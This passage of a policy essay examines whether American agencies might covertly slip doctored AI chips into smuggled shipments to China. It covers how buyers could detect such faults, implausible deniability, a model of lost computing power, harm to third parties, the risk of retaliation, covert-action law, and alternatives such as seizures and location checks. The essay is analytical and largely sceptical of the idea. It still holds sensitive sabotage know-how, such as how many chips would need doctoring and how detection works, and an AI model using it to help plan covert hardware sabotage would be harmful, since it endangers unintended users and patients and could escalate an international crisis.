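A buyer with 125 cards collects as much evidence in a year as one with 1,500 does in a month, provided he replaces broken cards and the failure rate stays the same. The smallest customers may never notice anything. A university with one eight-card server would see no failures in 36 percent of months even if the rate were 12 percent a month.

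Large Chinese operators are well placed to do this kind of counting. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Each ticket records which GPU was affected, what went wrong and when. Hardware accounts for 41 percent of the tickets, the building's power and cooling or similar causes for 13 percent, and software for 46 percent. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system at Google identifies faulty components with over 95 percent precision and recall, so it is rarely wrong when it identifies a part as faulty and rarely misses a faulty one. However, its engineers trained it on known kinds of fault, and it identifies which part broke but not why.

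### Faults that unrelated sellers share

A buyer may learn more from the pattern of failures than from their number. Failures should be concentrated in one dealer's cards if that dealer sells bad ones, and in the oldest and most heavily used cards if age is the cause. A machine that has had a problem tends to have it again. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one server that lost contact with a GPU twice in about a month and another that did so three times in ten months. At Meta, investigators traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

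None of these explanations fits the same unusual fault appearing in cards from several unrelated sellers. Even if every seller were dishonestly selling worn-out cards, those cards would be unlikely to all fail in the same unusual way.

A shared fault still would not prove that a government was responsible. A few very large diversions seem to supply much of the market, so several dealers could be selling from the same damaged shipment. The manufacturer may also have made a mistake. Salpekar and colleagues report that one bug in the drives' own software caused an increasing number of storage drives at Meta to fail. A Chinese buyer of banned chips cannot ask Nvidia about a suspected defect, but he can read what lawful operators publish. If Meta and IBM had the same problem with the same model, he could stop worrying about sabotage. If nobody outside China had seen it, a foreign government would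 be a better explanation than a crooked dealer.

### How prior suspicion changes the answer

Two buyers can blame different people for the same failures if they began with different suspicions of sabotage. Suppose a strange run of failures is five times as likely if someone sabotaged the cards as if no one did. By Bayes' rule, each buyer should multiply his prior odds of sabotage by five. A buyer who thought there was a 1 percent chance of sabotage should raise it to about 5 percent and go on blaming the dealer, while one who started at 30 percent should raise it to 68 percent.

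The Chinese government was suspicious well before any chip was publicly known to have failed in this way. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator worried that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. In the statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature, and it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the same background.

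An Nvidia spokesperson denied the charge that evening, telling a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and that no one could control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. A summons is not usually a penalty in itself under Chinese law. But *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that the authorities also questioned Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent about why they wanted American processors. By then, Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturers.

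The regulator cited American proposals and the opinions of unnamed experts, which are weak evidence about what was inside an H20. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) notes that Representative Bill Foster had indeed proposed a tracking requirement in May, and the Trump administration had backed location checks in the week before the summons. Beijing may have been sincerely worried, but it also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and accusing Nvidia served that purpose whether or not officials believed the accusation.

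A suspicious government is a poor target for deniable sabotage because it may blame Washington for failures that a hot room or a careless repairer caused. Some false alarms would occur by chance. If 20 operators each checked their failures every month with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month would be 64 percent. The poor quality of used cards would add more. Although bad goods might lead a trusting buyer to overlook sabotage, they could convince a suspicious one that he had found it, even if no American agency had touched a chip.

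### Deniability that few people believe

Washington might not need Beijing to believe its denials. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that scholars and officials have confused whether people can see who was behind a covert act with whether the government responsible admits it. American directives have defined covert action as action in which the government's role is neither apparent nor acknowledged. In practice, that role has often been apparent but not acknowledged, which they call implausible deniability.

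British officials drew a similar distinction in 1964 between "untraceable" and "deniable" operations. In an untraceable operation, Britain's hand "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". In a deniable one, there might be good evidence of British involvement, but ministers would still find it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. President Nasser of Egypt, for example, knew who was behind one deniable operation in Yemen and sent its leaders a Christmas card.

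Counterfeit and refurbished GPUs would do little to prevent an operation from being traced once failures were frequent or shared an unusual pattern, but they might still keep it deniable. An American official could blame fakes, old cards and repair shops, and Chinese investigators would have to explain publicly why their evidence ruled those out. They would also have to discuss the chips that Chinese companies had obtained through smugglers, including some for state institutions.

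Cormac and Aldrich give several reasons why a government might accept such thin cover. An open secret can show resolve without forcing the other side to retaliate, since both can pretend not to know. One of their examples is Western aid to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s. Britain's foreign secretary refused to deny that MI6 was sending arms, because a denial would have reduced the pressure on Moscow. Ambiguity can also make a state look more powerful than it is. The KGB considered its forgeries successful even after they were exposed, because they might remind a foreign leader of things the Americans really had done. Weiss's belief that the CIA's program would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it rests on a similar idea.

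In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) offers another explanation: covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences on whom a state's power depends. On this view, a denial's success depends on its audience. A story about crooked dealers might satisfy an American audience while confirming a Chinese audience's belief that American chips are dangerous.

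The argument for implausible deniability applies only partly to doctored chips. Most of Cormac and Aldrich's examples are armed interventions, in which the fighting could continue after everyone had guessed who was paying for it. A hidden fault in a chip stops being useful once the buyer knows what to look for. Discovery might help if the purpose were to make Chinese companies distrust smuggled chips, but thin cover would not be enough to keep those chips failing for years. Cormac and Aldrich also warn that rumors are hard to control once they spread. During the insurgency in Iraq, for example, people said that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers to punish the country. If a government let Beijing suspect that it had sabotaged some chips, it would have little hope of persuading Chinese officials that the others had worn out.

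## What doctored AI chips could achieve, and at what cost

Nobody appears to have argued publicly and in detail for passing doctored AI chips to China through smugglers. Several officials and writers have called for sabotage in terms broad enough to include it, and others have argued against sabotaging rival AI projects by any method.

### Who has proposed sabotage, and who opposes it

John Ratcliffe, who soon became CIA director, came closest to an official proposal at his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025. He talked about Taiwan's dominance in advanced semiconductors and said the agency must "disrupt how our adversaries are dealing with their supply chain issues," according to The Washington Times (2025). He did not say how, at least in public. In *Senate Intelligence Committee Chairman Cotton's Opening Remarks at the Confirmation Hearing*, the chairman asked for bolder covert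 action in general. A month earlier, the historian Calder Walton and Kevin Quinlan, a supply chain executive, had urged Washington to study what kinds of sabotage had worked in the past, mainly so that it could protect itself.

Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI, go further in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They want the United States to "actively delay" China's progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They blacked out the lines that follow, so readers of the published version can't tell whether their methods included altered chips.

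The best-known argument about sabotaging AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The methods they describe range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers as a last resort. They do not include slipping altered chips into smuggled shipments.

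A passage Kellerman quotes in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* suggests changing how chips work. A chip could check its own location and shut down or run more slowly in an unauthorized country. Such a chip would not be doctored, because the idea is public and a buyer could find out about the location lock before paying.

Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that it would deter anyone. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line and that each side can see an attack coming. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, also questions whether sabotage can stop a rival's progress at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the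 methods countries might use against each other's projects as an open research question.

These critics are thinking more of cyberattacks and strikes than of chips, but one difficulty they raise is worse for chips. Deterrence requires a rival to know about the threat, but doctored chips work only while they remain secret, so they might delay China but could not deter it.

### How much computing power China would lose

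The share of its AI computing power that China would lose is roughly

*L* = *s* × *d* × *r*,

where *s* is the smuggled share of that computing power, *d* is the share of smuggled chips that the saboteur has doctored, and *r* is the share of its output that each doctored chip loses. Epoch AI's median estimate puts *s* at about a third. If a tenth of the smuggled chips lost 30 percent of their output, China would lose 1 percent of its computing power. The saboteur would have to doctor about 66,000 H100-equivalents to take away about 20,000.

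China keeps adding chips and would eventually make up this loss, so it can also be expressed as a delay. If capacity doubles every *T* years, the delay is *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *L*)). The last column of the table uses an assumed doubling time of one year. If doubling took two years, the delays would be twice as long.

| What changes | Smuggled share | Share doctored | Output lost per chip | Total loss | Delay |
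|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 33% | 10% | 30% | 1.0% | 5 days |
| Less smuggling | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.3% | 2 days |
| More smuggling | 57% | 10% | 30% | 1.7% | 9 days |
| Doctored chips stop working | 33% | 10% | 100% | 3.3% | 18 days |
| Half are doctored | 33% | 50% | 30% | 5.0% | 27 days |
| Half are doctored and stop working | 33% | 50% | 100% | 16.7% | 3 months |

The 57 percent is the top of Epoch's range. Kellerman takes the 10 percent from Grunewald and Fist, who estimated that in 2024 smuggled chips made up 10 percent of China's capacity for training models and 6 percent of its capacity for running them. Their higher estimates were 40 percent for training and 30 percent for running.

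The last two rows are probably out of reach because the saboteur would have to doctor about 330,000 H100-equivalents, and buyers would soon notice. Even if each test had only a 10 percent chance of detecting a doctored chip, 100 independent tests would expose the operation more than 99 percent of the time.

The other rows also make the saboteur's task look easier than it would be, because nobody can doctor a chip already running in a Chinese data center. If half the smuggled chips had arrived before the operation began, the saboteur would have to doctor a fifth of the later ones to reach a tenth of the total.

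The formula could also understate the damage. When thousands of GPUs train a model together, they repeatedly wait for each other's results, so a slow one can hold up the rest. If every cluster of smuggled chips contained some doctored ones and the operators did nothing, all the smuggled chips might run 30 percent slower, and China would lose 10 percent of its computing power. But an operator who sees one chip holding up thousands of others has a strong incentive to remove it. Removing all the doctored chips would reduce China's computing power by 3.3 percent until it replaced them.

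Concentrating the damage in one important cluster would help the saboteur more. Suppose a leading developer had 100,000 H100-equivalents, including all 66,000 doctored chips. It would lose a fifth of its computing power, or 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would set it back about four months if its capacity doubles every year. But the saboteur would have to steer the chips to that developer through brokers who may resell them several times. The Chinese government could also make up the loss from other companies' data centers, since it is only about 1 percent of the national total.

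Distrust could have a larger effect than the faults. If fear of sabotage led buyers to turn down a fifth of the smuggled chips they would otherwise buy, China would lose 6.7 percent of its computing power, several times more than in the starting case. If buyers responded only by testing more, as high black-market prices suggest most would, the loss would be small. A week of tests takes up about half a percent of the working life of a chip that lasts four years.

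A model of much more violent attacks also suggests that damaging existing chips achieves little. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates how far air strikes and similar attacks would set back each country's progress toward superintelligence. In the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing computing power, and nothing else, caused little delay, because each year's new chips outnumbered the last year's. Destroying chip factories had a peak effect nearly ten times as large. Defenders could also offset much of the damage by giving 90 percent of the surviving computing power to their leading company.

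The model assumes that the country keeps racing and can keep adding chips quickly. Export controls make this harder for China than for the United States, so China might recover more slowly than the model implies. Still, if destroying half of a country's chips causes little delay, slowing a few percent of them would hardly matter. The result for factories suggests that stopping chips from reaching China would be more useful than damaging some of those that do.

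### The case for trying it anyway

Supporters of sabotage could start by arguing that China's dependence on foreign chips makes its buyers willing to accept a good deal of risk. In a text the Hudson Institute published, David Feith writes that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer. He cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. In *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, Axios quotes Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, as saying that large-scale smuggling showed "enormous desperation" for advanced chips.

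But even Huawei's output is large compared with the likely damage. If a B300 counts as about two and a half H100s, Huawei will make between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, it could replace the 20,000 lost in the starting case in three to seven weeks. China would still be worse off, because other customers want those chips. Smugglers could replace the rest if their routes stayed open, as an operation of this kind requires.

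Sabotage could also reduce China's dependence on American chips, which is what makes the sabotage possible. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Beijing has been keeping its access to American chips while building up its own industry, so it already wants independence. But many Chinese companies still go to great trouble to get Nvidia's chips, and a run of unexplained failures could persuade some of them to buy Huawei's when official pressure has not.

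A second argument is that buyers of smuggled chips have no recourse. Nvidia told Axios that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and a buyer can hardly sue the smuggler. This matters less for GPUs than it would for unusual equipment, because a Chinese data center puts thousands of identical GPUs to work immediately and can compare them with one another. A Soviet plant with one stolen memory tester had little to compare it with. Independent repair shops in China also provide some of the help that Nvidia won't.

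Doctored chips could also delay China without the United States having to bomb a data center or admit anything. Harris and Harris acknowledge that delaying China risks escalation, but reply that building superintelligence would probably provoke retaliation anyway. That might justify accepting some risk for a long delay, but it is a poor reason to accept it for a delay of five days, especially since the saboteur could not choose when those days came.

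### Harm to other people and to Nvidia

Not all smuggled chips go to weapons laboratories or leading AI developers. C4ADS documents university purchases as one route, and a university may use its chips for medical research or share them with a teaching hospital. A chip that stopped working there would be a nuisance, but one that gave wrong results could affect a patient's treatment. The FBI had the same problem in Operation Intering because, according to Lux Capital, it was never certain where the altered goods ended up.

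Some of the chips would probably end up outside China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had obtained advanced chips, some of which leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. If one in twenty of the 66,000 doctored H100-equivalents were diverted this way, about 3,300 would reach buyers the United States did not want to harm. American officials could not warn those buyers without revealing the operation.

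Nvidia would have much to lose. The 66,000 doctored H100-equivalents are about 0.4 percent of estimated American output for 2026, and customers for the rest would have to wonder whether their own chips had been altered. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, denied during the dispute over the H20 that the company's chips had kill switches or backdoors, and warned that such features would undermine trust in American technology. Nvidia said in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Has Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting* that trustworthy systems "never will be" built that way. Discovery of the operation would make these denials look false, even if the government had altered the chips without telling Nvidia.

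American companies faced a similar problem after documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it. In 2014 Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama that such practices would destroy confidence in the industry. Equipment altered to fail would give customers more reason to buy elsewhere than equipment altered only to spy on them.

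The government would also have trouble getting the company's help. Someone who knows the chip's design and testing would have to make the fault believable, and someone in the sales chain might have to let a suspicious order through. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling (2026)* reports that 15 security and AI policy experts, including a former CIA inspector general, wrote to the Justice Department in November 2026 asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips. An executive who knowingly let such an order through for the CIA would be doing what the letter alleges and could not explain why.

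### Retaliation and misreading

China could retaliate in kind. Harris and Harris write that American data centers depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, some of which have no other supplier, and that China could alter many of them for spying or sabotage. The dependence is real, though Harris and Harris have an interest in stressing the danger because they are calling for a large security program. Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, told a House committee that China is trying to dominate the market for simpler, older types of chip and aims to capture 56 percent of the entire global semiconductor market by 2030. Cars, power equipment and weapons all use the older types. China would not need smugglers to deliver altered parts, because American companies buy most of their Chinese parts legally and in large quantities.

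Washington would also find it harder to object to attacks on its own AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another country attacks those systems. Other governments would be less willing to support the sanctions if they knew the United States had been sabotaging Chinese data centers.

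The greatest danger would come in a crisis. If the chips in a Chinese military data center began to fail during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might take this for the start of an attack and act before they lost more equipment. The timing might be a coincidence, because a saboteur may have no way to postpone a delayed fault once the chip has been sold. Even ordinary failures could look like an attack if China had discovered an earlier sabotage operation. This risk is hard to quantify, but it could easily outweigh the value of a delay measured in days.

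### The law on covert action

American law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. The president must approve each operation in a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The administration must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees in a "timely fashion" and explain the delay.

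Congress adopted most of these rules in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, but it already required notice of significant intelligence activities in 1982. If Casey kept Weiss's program from Congress, the legality of doing so was doubtful even then. The current law exempts traditional counterintelligence and law enforcement, so the FBI might argue that an operation like Intering needs no finding. That argument would be hard to sustain if the program's main purpose were to slow China's AI industry. A finding also cannot authorize anyone to break American law, so exporting the chips would need a license or an exemption.

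International law is less settled. No treaty deals specifically with such sabotage in peacetime, and the ban on exploding portable objects does not cover a chip that merely fails. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force, but most lawyers would probably not count slowing down computers as force unless the fault caused deaths or serious destruction. States also may not coerce each other in matters that each may decide for itself, such as economic policy. It is debatable whether hidden faults count as coercion, since the victim does not know that anyone is pressuring it.

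Governments also disagree about sovereignty. France holds that a cyber operation causing harmful effects on another state's territory can violate that state's sovereignty, while Britain has argued that sovereignty is a general principle that does not create a separate rule for such operations. Under France's view, deliberately breaking machines in a Chinese data center would probably be unlawful.

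The United States could try to justify doctored chips as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that responds to another state's illegal act. It would have to show that the Chinese state had violated an international obligation and that the response was proportionate. Smuggling alone would not establish a violation, because it breaks American export law, which does not bind China. The United States would also find it hard to make this case while denying the operation.

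### Seizure, location checks and licensed sales

Seizing a chip removes all of its computing power, so it has the same effect as doctoring three or four chips that each lose 30 percent. To match the starting case, investigators would have to keep about 20,000 H100-equivalents out of China, worth about $500 million at $25,000 each. The Department of Justice seized over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in Operation Gatekeeper, at most about a tenth of that amount. But prosecutors in the Supermicro case trace $510 million of servers to China in two months of 2025. Stopping that scheme for those two months would have kept about as much computing power from China as the whole doctoring operation, without sending anyone a faulty chip.

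Prosecution is slow, and a smuggler who stays in China may never face trial. Alperovitch recommends civil penalties, which require less proof. The government could fine a company, take away its right to export, or bar it from public contracts without winning a criminal case. These penalties would put more pressure on established firms than on a two-person front company. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) questions whether export controls on China are as powerful as their supporters claim, and stricter penalties cannot fix every weakness in them.

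Location checks would help investigators find out where chips have gone. A computer at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the time the chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers, since the signal has to travel there and back. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. Kellerman describes a test that located an H100 to within about 500 kilometers. That would be precise enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Beijing, but not northern Vietnam from southern China.

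The proposed Chip Security Act would require such checks. Alperovitch, who supports them, stresses that they would not shut a chip down. An owner could evade them by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but inspectors could then start with the chips that had stopped responding. The checks would somewhat damage foreign buyers' trust, as Beijing's reaction to the idea has shown, but less than a hidden fault would, because buyers would know about the checks and the chips would still work.

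*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) summarizes a Reuters report that American authorities have used a more secret form of tracking, hiding devices in selected shipments of AI servers, usually in the packaging but sometimes inside the servers themselves. Anyone who can put a tracker inside a server has some of the physical access that doctoring requires, though planting a tracker takes much less technical skill. As far as has been reported, the authorities used this access only to gather evidence. The report also gave smugglers a reason to open the servers they receive.

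Licensed sales would reduce the demand for smuggled chips by giving Chinese companies a legal source. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has described winning the AI race as a matter of market share, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. Alperovitch thinks Washington should grant no licenses for advanced AI chips. Sales keep Chinese customers using American technology, but they also supply the computing power that sabotage is meant to take away. By Grunewald's estimate, about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China under the new licenses in 2026. Refusing half of those licenses would have denied China as much computing power as doctoring 66,000 smuggled chips.
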